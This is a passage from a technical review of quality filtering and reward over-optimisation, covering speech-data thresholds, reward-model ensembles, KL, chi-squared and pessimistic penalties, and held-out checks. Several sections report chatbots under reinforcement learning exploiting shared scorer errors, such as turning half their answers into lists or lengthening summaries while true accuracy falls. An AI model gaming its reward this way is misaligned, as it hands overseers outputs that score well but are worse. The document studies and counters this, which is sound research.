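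They trained two text-to-speech models, VALL-E and NaturalSpeech 2, on the largest subset and then fine-tuned them on the two stricter ones in turn. Twenty native speakers rated the results. The table shows the ratings for voices that were not in the training data, each with a margin of error of about 0.1.

| Training stage | Minimum predicted MOS | Hours | VALL-E naturalness | NaturalSpeech 2 naturalness |
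|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.6 | 7,226 | 3.27 | 2.64 |
| Then Standard | 3.8 | 4,056 | 3.36 | 3.14 |
| Then Premium | 4.0 | 945 | 3.45 | 3.36 |

Naturalness improved at every stage, most clearly for NaturalSpeech 2. Both models also made fewer pronunciation errors, as measured by a speech recogniser. The Premium subset contains 7% of the corpus, so this is good evidence that fairly strict filtering can be useful.

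This result doesn't show that training on the Premium subset alone would work as well, because each model had already learned from thousands of hours of more varied speech. Each stage also added more training, which could account for some of the improvement, and there was no comparison model fine-tuned for equally long on randomly chosen clips. Premium clips were also longer, averaging 8.3 seconds compared with 6.6 in Basic, which may have helped the models learn the rhythm of whole sentences.

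#### The best threshold depends on the model

In *TTSOps*, Seki, Takamichi and colleagues (2025) trained separate text-to-speech models on data filtered at different thresholds. They used two models, FastSpeech 2 and GlowTTS, and about 60,000 Japanese utterances from 2,719 speakers on YouTube. Their fixed filter used NISQA, which predicts ratings of naturalness, noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness, and kept only utterances that exceeded the threshold on all five.

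They compared this filter with one that selects utterances by their estimated effect on the trained voice:

1. Train the text-to-speech model on all the utterances.
2. Have it read the same 100 sentences in every speaker's voice, and predict the MOS of each voice with another scorer, UTMOS.
3. Train a small model to predict a speaker's result from any one of that speaker's original utterances.
4. Keep the utterances with the highest predictions and retrain the text-to-speech model on them.

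The table shows the percentage of speakers whose synthetic voice reached an acceptable predicted MOS. The minimum acceptable score was that of the worst voice from a model trained on studio recordings of 100 people.

| Utterances kept | FastSpeech 2, fixed filter | FastSpeech 2, selected by effect | GlowTTS, fixed filter | GlowTTS, selected by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | – | 0% | – |
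| 31,038 | 64% | 72% | 1% | 1% |
| 20,390 | 61% | 73% | 3% | 11% |
| 12,172 | 66% | 78% | 26% | 56% |
| 5,128 | 58% | 65% | 76% | 85% |

With FastSpeech 2, both filters gave the best results when they kept 12,172 utterances and worse results when they kept 5,128. With GlowTTS, the strictest threshold gave by far the best results. Both models used the same NISQA scores and training data, so the best threshold depends on the model being trained as well as on the scorer.

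FastSpeech 2 may have declined because it had too little data, so the decline isn't clear evidence of over-optimisation. Every model was trained for the same number of steps, which meant about 310 passes through the smallest set but about 130 through the next smallest. The comparison between the two filters is also somewhat circular, because Seki and colleagues used UTMOS both to choose the utterances and to judge the resulting voices.

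They partly addressed this with a listening test, in which 500 people rated voices from models trained on all the data or on about 12,000 utterances. Selecting by effect gave the best ratings for both models, but the advantage was smaller for GlowTTS, where UTMOS scores matched the listeners' ratings less closely. The test compared filtering methods at only one dataset size, so it doesn't show whether people would also have noticed the decline at the strictest threshold.

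Cleaning the recordings made strict filtering much less important. With the mildest NISQA threshold, GlowTTS produced acceptable voices for less than 1% of speakers before the researchers cleaned every utterance with Miipher, a speech-restoration model, and for 84% afterward. This suggests that the strict filter had helped GlowTTS mostly by removing noise. When noise is the problem, cleaning the recordings lets a developer keep far more of them.

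### Does optimising speech scores flatten intonation?

Strict quality filters can make outputs less natural, although the clearest case comes from reinforcement learning. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) reports on text-to-speech models rewarded either for low transcription error (the share of characters that a speech recogniser gets wrong) or for speech to which a model assigns high probability. The voices became easier to understand but nearly monotone. Neither score rewards lively intonation, and an even delivery may well be easier for a recogniser to transcribe.

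The researchers then trained the model on human judgements instead, collecting about 200 preference pairs per round. This restored conversational intonation while keeping the transcription error rate competitive. The experiment used Korean call-centre phrases, so the result may not carry over directly to audiobooks or acting.

These rewards differ from predicted listener ratings, so the result doesn't show that a MOS predictor would have the same effect. Developers do use such predictors as rewards, and *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the UTMOS score. Since listeners rate naturalness directly, a good predictor might penalise a monotone voice, at least until training pushes the model towards speech that the predictor rates wrongly.

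Filters applied before any quality scorer can also favour even delivery. Seki and colleagues removed groups of recordings in which the voice varied too much, because such groups might contain several speakers. They acknowledge that this can also remove recordings of a single speaker whose style varies. Ma and colleagues dropped clips that their speech recogniser transcribed with low confidence, which could include whispering, shouting or laughter as well as bad audio. Neither team measured how much expressive speech its filter removed.

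### Which links are shown, and which are inferred?

A quality filter makes outputs less natural only if it favours some kinds of item, the generator reproduces that bias, and people find the result less natural.

For images, the audit shows that the LAION predictor is biased. It is reasonable to infer that generators reproduce this bias, since they imitate their training data, but neither the audit nor Krea's reports test this with everything else held fixed. It is even less certain that the filter causes the "AI look", because the comparison of Flux Dev with DanceFlux shows that reward training can push images in the same direction without changing the original data.

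For speech, Ma and colleagues tested how the filtering threshold affected human ratings, and naturalness improved. But their listeners rated individual clips, so they couldn't tell whether a voice that reads every sentence in the same pleasant tone becomes tiresome over an audiobook.

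## Do ensembles and conservative objectives prevent over-optimisation?

A filter with a single scorer has no protection against that scorer's mistakes. Researchers have proposed two main remedies. An ensemble combines the scores of several scorers, in the hope that they make different mistakes. A conservative objective lowers the score of items that a scorer has probably misjudged. Both reduce over-optimisation in most tests, but ensembles miss errors that all their members share, and conservative objectives tend to favour typical items. Nearly all the tests involved choosing replies at generation time or reinforcement learning, so applying their results to filtering training data is mostly inference.

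### Combining several scores

Suppose three scorers rate one chatbot reply 9, 8 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. The table shows three common ways to combine the ratings.

| Rule | Ratings 9, 8, 2 | Ratings 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.3 | 6 |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 |
| Mean − λ · variance, with λ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 6 |

With a threshold of 5, the mean keeps both replies, while the other two rules reject the first. Rejecting it is correct if the third scorer has detected an invented fact, but not if that scorer merely underrates jokes.

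The variance of 9, 8 and 2 is 9.6, so the penalty pushes the combined score below the lowest rating. Doubling every rating would double the mean but quadruple the variance, so λ has to be chosen to suit the rating scale. The penalty also ignores whether the outlier is high or low, so ratings of 2, 3 and 9 receive the same penalty.

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble also requires the scorers to share a common zero. A reward model's scores for one prompt can all shift by any constant without changing their order, so the minimum might come from the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* addresses this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

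When used as a data filter, the minimum rule keeps an item only if every scorer passes it, as Ali and colleagues required for their web pages. At the same cutoff, it keeps fewer items than any single scorer would, so a fair comparison requires lowering the ensemble's cutoff until the pass rates match.

### The first two experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the 2022 gold-scorer experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of replies. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human raters disagree. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies per prompt (about 8.4 nats).

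Using the ensemble's minimum score, or penalising variance among its scores, led to no over-optimisation. Using the mean score did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single scorer, raising the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Four scorers did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse. Ensembles also helped larger reward models, so they provide a benefit beyond that of size alone.

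This was a favourable test because the gold model that judged the results also supplied every label, apart from the random flips. The labels therefore couldn't contain a systematic bias that all five scorers would learn, such as human raters' preference for long answers.

*Helping or Herding?* used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 scorers per task and size. Within each set of 25, accuracy on ordinary comparisons was almost identical. Yet two scorers with different pretraining picked different best replies from the same 16 more than half the time.

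Those differences made the ensembles useful. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single scorer beat unselected ones in 85.3% of comparisons on average, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% for five scorers that shared their pretraining and 90% for five with separate pretraining. Taking the mean of the scores usually worked as well as the more cautious rules, unlike in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. One possible reason is that selection here went no further than the best of 64, or 3.2 nats, where a single scorer's largest errors matter less.

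Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that all five scorers shared. In the human comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the scorers measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made mistakes easier to avoid.

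According to the paper, an ensemble's members disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same direction far from their training data. Because they learned from the same comparisons, a slight preference for longer answers in that data may lead every member to score very long answers very highly. In the florid pool, the minimum rule would remove ornate replies if a second scorer rated them low, but even three scorers would let them through if all of them overrated ornate writing.

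### Why adding scorers may not help much

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the error survives averaging. If J scorers have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

The first part shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρσ². The ensemble is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. For four real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share.

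They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose three scorers all give a florid reply 9. Its quality may be 9, or it may be 4 with all three scorers overrating it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart. If the scorers' average errors on a prompt are equal, the expected variance between their scores is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

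The variance between an ensemble's scorers is large when their errors are independent, but averaging already removes most of those errors. When the scorers share an error, the variance is close to zero, so a variance penalty misses the errors that distort the mean score most.

Detecting an error that all of an ensemble's members share requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a program that checks the answer. Another learned judge may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges kept out of the ensembles. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where style matters more.

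In the main test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. No rule was clearly better than the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error that barely excludes zero. Only 3% of the chatbot's answers were right, so the judges had few correct ones to choose from.

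Over-optimisation can still occur with an ensemble when reinforcement learning runs for a long time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a chatbot trained on the combined judgements of several language models became more accurate on GSM8K at first. Later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The reward curve was smoother with the ensemble, but the chatbot had apparently found kinds of answer that all the evaluators overrated.

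### Lowering scores that are probably wrong

#### KL penalties

The oldest conservative objective penalises a chatbot for moving away from its starting point. During reinforcement learning, a reply y to prompt x earns

score(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, averaged over the chatbot's replies, is β times the KL divergence.

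Gao and colleagues trained chatbots with several values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached. A stronger penalty made the chatbot settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so they compare it to early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score with no measurable gain in the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

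Limiting optimisation can still help a lot. In a summarisation experiment by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a language-model judge preferred a chatbot's summaries to human ones 40.2% of the time when the chatbot was trained with a KL penalty, and 7.2% of the time without it. The KL penalty also works well alongside an ensemble. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. When they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised its variance, β = 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score.

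For a hard threshold that keeps a fraction q of the pool, the KL divergence is ln(1/q), so limiting KL is the same as limiting strictness. A cap of 3 nats, for example, means keeping at least 5% of the pool. If quality depends only on the distance moved, as in the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty gives a filter no benefit beyond that of a looser threshold.

#### Regularised best-of-n

A penalty can also apply to single replies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compare three versions, each of which picks the reply with the highest adjusted score:

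- KL: score + β · ln π₀(y|x), which marks down replies that the chatbot was unlikely to write.
- Wasserstein: score − β · (average distance from y to all the candidates), where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. This marks down replies that differ in meaning from the rest.
- Length: score − β / (number of tokens in y), which marks down short replies.

They generated 128 replies to each prompt and tested five reward models on three sets of prompts, with another reward model as the gold scorer. The figures in the table are win rates against plain best-of-n, so plain best-of-n itself would score 50%.

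| Penalty | Lowest of 15 win rates | Highest of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 13.9% | 50.0% |
| Wasserstein | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Length | 49.9% | 54.8% |

The 62.2% came from a reward model whose rankings barely correlated with the gold scorer's (0.09). With that model, a randomly chosen reply beat the best-of-n reply 52.7% of the time, and the most typical reply, chosen without a reward model, beat it 57.4% of the time. With the most accurate reward model, the Wasserstein penalty made no difference.

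The length penalty was the most reliable method, but its gains come from favouring longer replies. If the gold scorer also overrates length, as many reward models do, some of the improvement is not real.

#### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace KL divergence with a measure that grows much faster under strict selection:

χ² = ½ · the average of (p′(x)/p(x) − 1)² over items x drawn from p

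If a hard threshold keeps a fraction q of the data, half the χ² divergence of the filtered data from the unfiltered data is ½(1/q − 1). This is 4.5 when keeping the top 10%, 49.5 for the top 1% and 499.5 for the top 0.1%, whereas KL divergence rises by only 2.3 nats with each tenfold cut.

The faster growth matches the growth of the worst-case error among the kept items. If the scores have a root-mean-square error of ε over the whole pool and the filter keeps a fraction q, the average absolute error among the kept items can be as large as ε/√q. With qualities between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.32 for the top 10%. For the top 1% it is 1.0, the entire scale, so good average accuracy over the pool no longer guarantees any accuracy among the kept items.

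Huang and colleagues maximise the average score minus β · χ². The solution multiplies the probability of each reply by

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where λ is a cutoff chosen so that these multipliers average 1. Replies below λ never appear, and above it the multiplier rises in a straight line. To apply the rule, they draw a batch of replies, calculate λ from their scores, and then accept new replies at random with probability proportional to the multiplier.

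The new rule has a better guarantee than best-of-n. If the scorer's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound on the shortfall in quality also falls by a factor of about 1,000, compared with about 100 for best-of-n with an ideal n. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n as n grew, but it didn't fall under the new rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the rule is too conservative and rarely beats best-of-n when n is well chosen. A related method that applies χ² during training won 39.2% of summary comparisons in tests by Xu and colleagues, about the same as an ordinary KL penalty.

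Part of the advantage disappears in data filtering. In best-of-n, drawing more replies makes selection stricter, and Huang and colleagues use β to control strictness separately. A top-fraction filter already allows this, because a developer can double the pool and still keep the top tenth.

#### Pessimistic reward models

Xu and colleagues change the scorer itself. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

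(its average score for the best-of-n replies it picks − its average score for ordinary replies) + β · (its loss on human comparisons)

Each training step takes the replies that the reward model scores highest in a batch and lowers their scores relative to those of ordinary replies. The second term counteracts this where the human comparisons support a high score, so only those replies keep their high scores.

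They tested 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and measured win rates against human summaries.

| Selection | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| Best of 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Best of 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic model produced a large improvement in the last row, although ordinary training with a KL penalty reached 40.2%. In the best-of-n rows, the ordinary model was still improving at n = 128, so there was no over-optimisation to prevent. The pessimistic model led there because it was a better scorer, and its lead narrowed as selection became stricter.

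*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach with many scorers, training a model against every proxy reward that correlates well enough with the true one. If the required correlation were 0.9, these proxies would include the scorer in the florid pool.

#### Caution about unfamiliar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of replies unlike those the reward model usually sees. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar replies, so the method uses its error as a warning:

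adjusted score = score − λ · (prediction error)²

The researchers trained this network on a 3-billion-parameter chatbot's replies to GSM8K training questions, then picked the best of 512 answers on three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
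| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty reduced over-optimisation on all three benchmarks but didn't eliminate it. Accuracy with the penalty still fell from its peak by 1.5 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH-500 and 7.5 on BigBench-Hard, compared with 7.7, 3.0 and 15.6 for the reward model alone. Choosing the most familiar answer, with no reward model (last column), did almost as well as the penalised reward model on GSM8K and better on the other two, so much of the gain came from relying less on a poor scorer.

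The largest predictor networks matched the reward model's features most closely but gave lower final accuracy. This was apparently because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar replies, which made them worse at flagging those replies.

### The same methods as data filters

Each method has a natural counterpart for choosing training data.

| Method | Filtering rule | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
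| Ensemble | Apply the threshold to the minimum, or to the mean minus λ · variance | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
| KL penalty | Set a lowest allowed pass rate | Reinforcement learning |
| Regularised best-of-n | Subtract β · average distance from the other candidates, then select | Generation only |
| Chi-squared | Above a cutoff, keep items with probability proportional to score minus cutoff | Generation; a related method in training |
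| Pessimistic reward model | Replace the scorer, then apply an ordinary threshold | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning |
| Caution | Subtract λ · squared prediction error, then select | Generation only |

All the rules in the middle column are inferred from the tests in the last column. The inference is fairly safe for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which builds its training set by best-of-n. But it doesn't account for the training step, in which a model may exaggerate whatever the selected replies have in common.

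Applying these methods to web pages requires more extrapolation, because web pages have no prompt and no set of rival replies. A developer would have to measure distance from something else, such as other pages on the same subject. The caution penalty would need a collection of ordinary pages to define what is familiar.

### Do soft thresholds help?

The GPT-3 developers made selection less strict with a soft threshold, which uses a random cutoff for each page. Other ways include sampling items in proportion to their scores, and applying a mild threshold and then deleting some of the remaining items at random.

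Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer wants to keep a tenth of the pool. The last column shows how much of the filtered set comes from the top 1% of the pool, where the scorer's worst errors may be.

| Rule | KL divergence (nats) | Mean score | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 2.3 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Sample in proportion to score above 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 9.8% |
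| Keep the top 50%, then one in five at random | 0.7 | 0.75 | 2% |
| Sample in proportion to score | 0.2 | 0.67 | 2% |

The second rule has the form of chi-squared regularisation. It moves the distribution less than a hard cut but keeps almost as many of the very highest scorers, so it offers little protection if the scorer overrates those items. In the florid pool, this kind of rule reaches a mean quality of at most 1.30, compared with 1.43 for the best hard cut.

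Random deletion is more useful when a developer chooses a strict threshold only to get a small dataset. Keeping 0.45% of the florid pool with a threshold alone requires a threshold of 3, which gives a mean quality of 0.26. If the developer instead sets the threshold at 1.5 and randomly keeps about one in 18 of the replies that pass, the dataset is the same size and its mean quality is 1.43. Random deletion can't help a developer who needs every item that passes.

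A soft rule doesn't prevent over-optimisation by itself. Gao's 2021 experiment used the GPT-3 developers' soft rule at all six settings, and accuracy still rose and then fell. At generation time, Ichihara and colleagues also tested a random version of the KL rule, which samples replies in proportion to π₀(y|x) · e^(score/β). It has a theoretical guarantee against a limited range of scoring errors, yet it won only 1.4% to 42.3% of comparisons with plain best-of-n. The test puts random rules at a disadvantage because a user sees only one reply, so a poor draw counts as a loss. A training set can benefit from the variety that random draws add, so the result is weak evidence about filtering.

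### What the remedies cost

Five scorers take about five times as much computing to run as one, which matters when the pool contains billions of pages. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computing as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less computing. Some share one large network and give each scorer its own small output layer, while others add a small set of trainable weights for each scorer. A third approach averages the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more computing to run than an ordinary scorer. Sharing more of the network reduces computing but may lead the scorers to share more errors, since separate pretraining gave the best ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*.

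Conservative rules also reject good items that are unusual. Suppose five scorers are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the five scores is on average about 1.2 points below true quality. For an unfamiliar kind of writing, where the standard deviation might be 2, it is about 2.3 points below. An experimental story would need to be more than a point better than a conventional one to pass the same threshold, even though no scorer is biased against it. Ichihara and colleagues also acknowledge that caution makes the selection worse when the reward model already agrees closely with the gold scorer.

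These penalties can also make a training set less varied. The Wasserstein penalty favours the reply closest to all the others, and the KL penalty favours wording that the chatbot is already likely to produce. The experiments measured gold scores, win rates or correct answers, which wouldn't show a loss of variety across the selected replies.

The penalty's effect on naturalness also depends on the text used to train the caution network. The network learned from a chatbot's own replies, so it wouldn't penalise the chatbot's habits, such as bullet points and cheerful openings, but it could penalise an unusual phrase that a person might well write. A developer who wanted natural prose could train the network on human writing instead, but the researchers didn't test this.

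## How can a simpler scorer and held-out checks show that a threshold is too strict?

A developer can't find a fault that affects all of a scorer's scores by analyzing those scores alone, so they need outside evidence. People's ratings are the best evidence, but collecting them for every possible filter is too expensive. A developer can instead keep a second, simpler scorer that plays no part in choosing the data, and watch how its scores change as the threshold rises. This can't replace people's ratings, but it can show where they are most needed.

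### What a simple check can measure

The chatbot company from the earlier examples could use any of these:

- counts of surface features, such as average length, repeated phrases, or the share of replies that contain a list or an apology
- a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word to tell the chatbot's replies from human ones
- the average probability of each word under the base model, meaning the language model before any training on selected replies
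- a checklist of yes-or-no questions, answered by another language model.

A simple check is useful mainly because its errors may differ from the learned scorer's. For example, a reward model can overrate ornate writing, which a count of repeated phrases doesn't measure. Simple checks are also easy to inspect. If the share of replies with an apology rises from 3% to 30%, anyone can see what has changed. *RAFT* found its emoji problem this way, when a simple measure of variety fell sharply.

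The linear classifier's accuracy also helps measure naturalness. Suppose half the texts are human and the classifier is right about a fraction a of new texts. Then a fraction of at least 2a − 1 of the chatbot's output would have to change to match the human texts. An accuracy of 70% means at least 40% would have to change, and the largest weights show which words most distinguish the chatbot's texts from the human ones. An accuracy of 50% is less informative, because the texts may differ in ways that single words don't show.

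A drop in the probability that the base model assigns to the chatbot's text suggests that the text is becoming odd, but a rise can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that the chatbot is relying on stock phrases.

### How to read a widening gap

If the filter's score keeps rising as the threshold gets stricter but the held-out check's score doesn't rise as much, the filter is probably selecting some examples that it scored too high. That gap alone doesn't show that the threshold is too strict, because ordinary noise also widens it while quality keeps rising. A drop in the held-out check's score is stronger evidence that it is.

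### Wouldn't a small scorer fail sooner?

Small scorers are worse judges, and over-optimisation sets in sooner with smaller reward models when they choose the replies. But a scorer used only to check the replies is under much less optimisation pressure, as a calculation shows.

Suppose quality has variance 1, the main scorer's errors have variance 1 and the simple check's errors have variance 4. All three are normally distributed, and the errors are independent of quality. A filter keeps the top 1% of replies.

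| Who selects the replies | Mean reading of the check | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Main scorer, with errors independent of the check's | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Main scorer, with errors correlated at 0.3 with the check's | 3.02 | 1.88 |
| The check itself | 5.96 | 1.19 |

In the first row, the check is right on average, although its errors are twice as large as the main scorer's. Its mean over 1,000 replies has a standard error of only about 0.07. In the last row, the same check is used to select the replies, so it favors those it scores too high and overstates quality fivefold.

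The middle row shows the limit of this reply, because a check that tends to make the same mistakes as the scorer overstates quality even if it isn't used to select data. For example, a rule that rates longer replies as better is a poor check on a reward model that also overrates length. It is much more useful for the developer to count the words and compare the count with human writing.

### How independent are other scorers?

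In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested how far a filter distorts later evaluation. Three learned scorers each picked 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, a pass rate of 0.8%, or 4.8 nats. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each selection and on a random one, then scored the models' English-to-Chinese translations. BLEURT is another learned metric, while chrF only compares characters. Lower scores are better only for MetricX.

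| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 59.7 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 61.9 | 24.0 |

Each scorer gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Scorers with similar designs and training data tended to rate the same model highest, so they are poor held-out checks for one another. Most of the metrics still rated filtering above random selection, which suggests that even this strict cut was useful. A held-out scorer may therefore be able to show that filtering helps, but not which filter is best.

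The disagreement was larger when a metric chose the translations themselves. When Comet picked from 20 candidates for each sentence, its own score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Comet also overstated quality relative to human ratings in a similar comparison, so there was some reason to take the fall in chrF seriously. But people have often preferred translations chosen this way to ordinary ones. A lower score on a simple check doesn't prove that the outputs are worse, but it is a reason to have people judge them.

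Pombal and colleagues also offer a way to measure the gap when two scorers use different scales. They train a small model to predict the main metric's score from several other metrics, using translations from models that the main metric hasn't influenced. For a model that it has influenced, they replace the main metric's score with the prediction. In most language pairs, the resulting scores ranked translations and systems closer to human judgements than the original metric did. A developer could train a similar predictor on unfiltered outputs, then treat any excess over the predicted score as a sign that the filter has selected for the scorer's errors.

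### Can simple rules match a learned scorer?

Sometimes they can, although the best-known comparison doesn't concern writing quality. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, developed STAT, a method that finds maths questions a small model struggles with and trains it on the skills it lacks. They normally find these questions with a reward model that scores each step of the small model's answers. They compared this with two simple rules:

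| How STAT identifies a difficult question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model gives low scores | 78.0% |
| Five attempts give five different answers | 79.8% |
| Answers average at least 800 words | 74.2% |

The rules worked about as well as the reward model and didn't need a second model. But they predicted whether an answer would be wrong, so the result doesn't show that length or consistency can identify unnatural prose.

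STAT treats a long answer as a sign of trouble, but other researchers have used length as a sign of good training data. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) discusses Zhao and colleagues' simple method of fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 longest replies in a dataset. The method is hard to beat, though not always the best. It may work because longer replies contain more to learn from, since length correlated at 0.92 with the number of different features that an interpretability tool found in the text. A length rule therefore needs testing on the task at hand before it can serve as a check.

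He and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds for the reward model. Final accuracy on a maths test was 52.8% when the thresholds flagged nothing as difficult, 56.4% at middle settings and 55.2% at the strictest. Accuracy again seems to peak in the middle, but the test had only about 4,000 questions, so the gap of about one point between the middle and strictest settings may be noise.

### Checklists as rewards and as checks

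In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) built a checklist automatically. For each of 256 pairs of replies, a reasoning model explained why one was better than the other. It then extracted rules from its explanations and merged the duplicates. A smaller language model judged whether each new reply satisfied each rule. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's reward was the learned reward model's score plus a rescaled share of the rules satisfied.

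The researchers trained for two passes through the data and tracked how often the chatbot's replies beat those of the model before reinforcement learning. With the learned reward alone, this win rate began to fall after step 52. It also fell in a run with a length penalty. The win rate held up when the checklist was added, but it also held up in a run that used only the learned reward with settings tuned to control length. Each measurement used 128 prompts, so the margin of error is up to about 9 percentage points, and small differences between the curves mean little.

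In a separate test against GPT-4, adjusted for length, the chatbot trained with the checklist won 21.6% of comparisons, compared with 15.1% for the one trained on the learned reward alone. Part of this gain came from an instruction to pass only concise replies and from the way Wang and Xiong scaled the checklist reward. Simplified versions without these features won between 14.5% and 16.5%. The experiment is decent evidence that a checklist can make a reward more robust, but it doesn't test a checklist as a check kept out of training, because the chatbot was also trained to satisfy the rules, and its scores on all of them rose.

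Zhang and colleagues point out in *Chasing the Tail* that a checklist can also fail to separate an excellent reply from a merely great one, because both may satisfy every item. They had a language model compare strong replies and add criteria that separated them. Training with these refined checklists raised a chatbot's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, from 0.300 to 0.351. A developer who uses a checklist as a check should make sure that the kept replies don't already get full marks, because the checklist can't show any improvement beyond that.

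### Does quality have a single peak?

If quality rises and then falls only once as selection gets stricter, a developer can search for the peak by testing a few settings. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best setting the hacking threshold. It is a limit on how hard to select, such as a value of n in best-of-n, so it isn't necessarily a cutoff score. Their theorem has three main conditions:

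1. Stronger selection makes a reply more likely relative to any reply with a lower score.
2. As selection strengthens, the proportional change in a reply's probability is greater for replies with higher scores.
3. True quality has upper and lower limits.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. The theorem then implies that average quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it changes direction, it may rise and then fall, which gives a hacking threshold, or fall and then rise.

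The third condition is too weak to support this conclusion. Suppose quality is 1 for replies ranked between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score, 1 for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average quality under best-of-n rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 at n = 45, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

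Gui and colleagues prove a safer version, published in October 2026. Let Q(u) be the average quality of replies whose score exceeds a fraction u of the pool. Average quality under best-of-n is then

V(n) = the average of Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ over u from 0 to 1

and V can't have more turns than Q. A single peak is guaranteed only if Q itself rises and then falls once, or moves in one direction. Real scorers may often satisfy this, but a developer can't assume it.

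#### Tuning best-of-n with labelled replies

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune for finding the peak. It needs a set of replies with both proxy scores and true quality, which may come from people or from a stronger model. The developer converts the proxy scores to ranks u and finds the n for which

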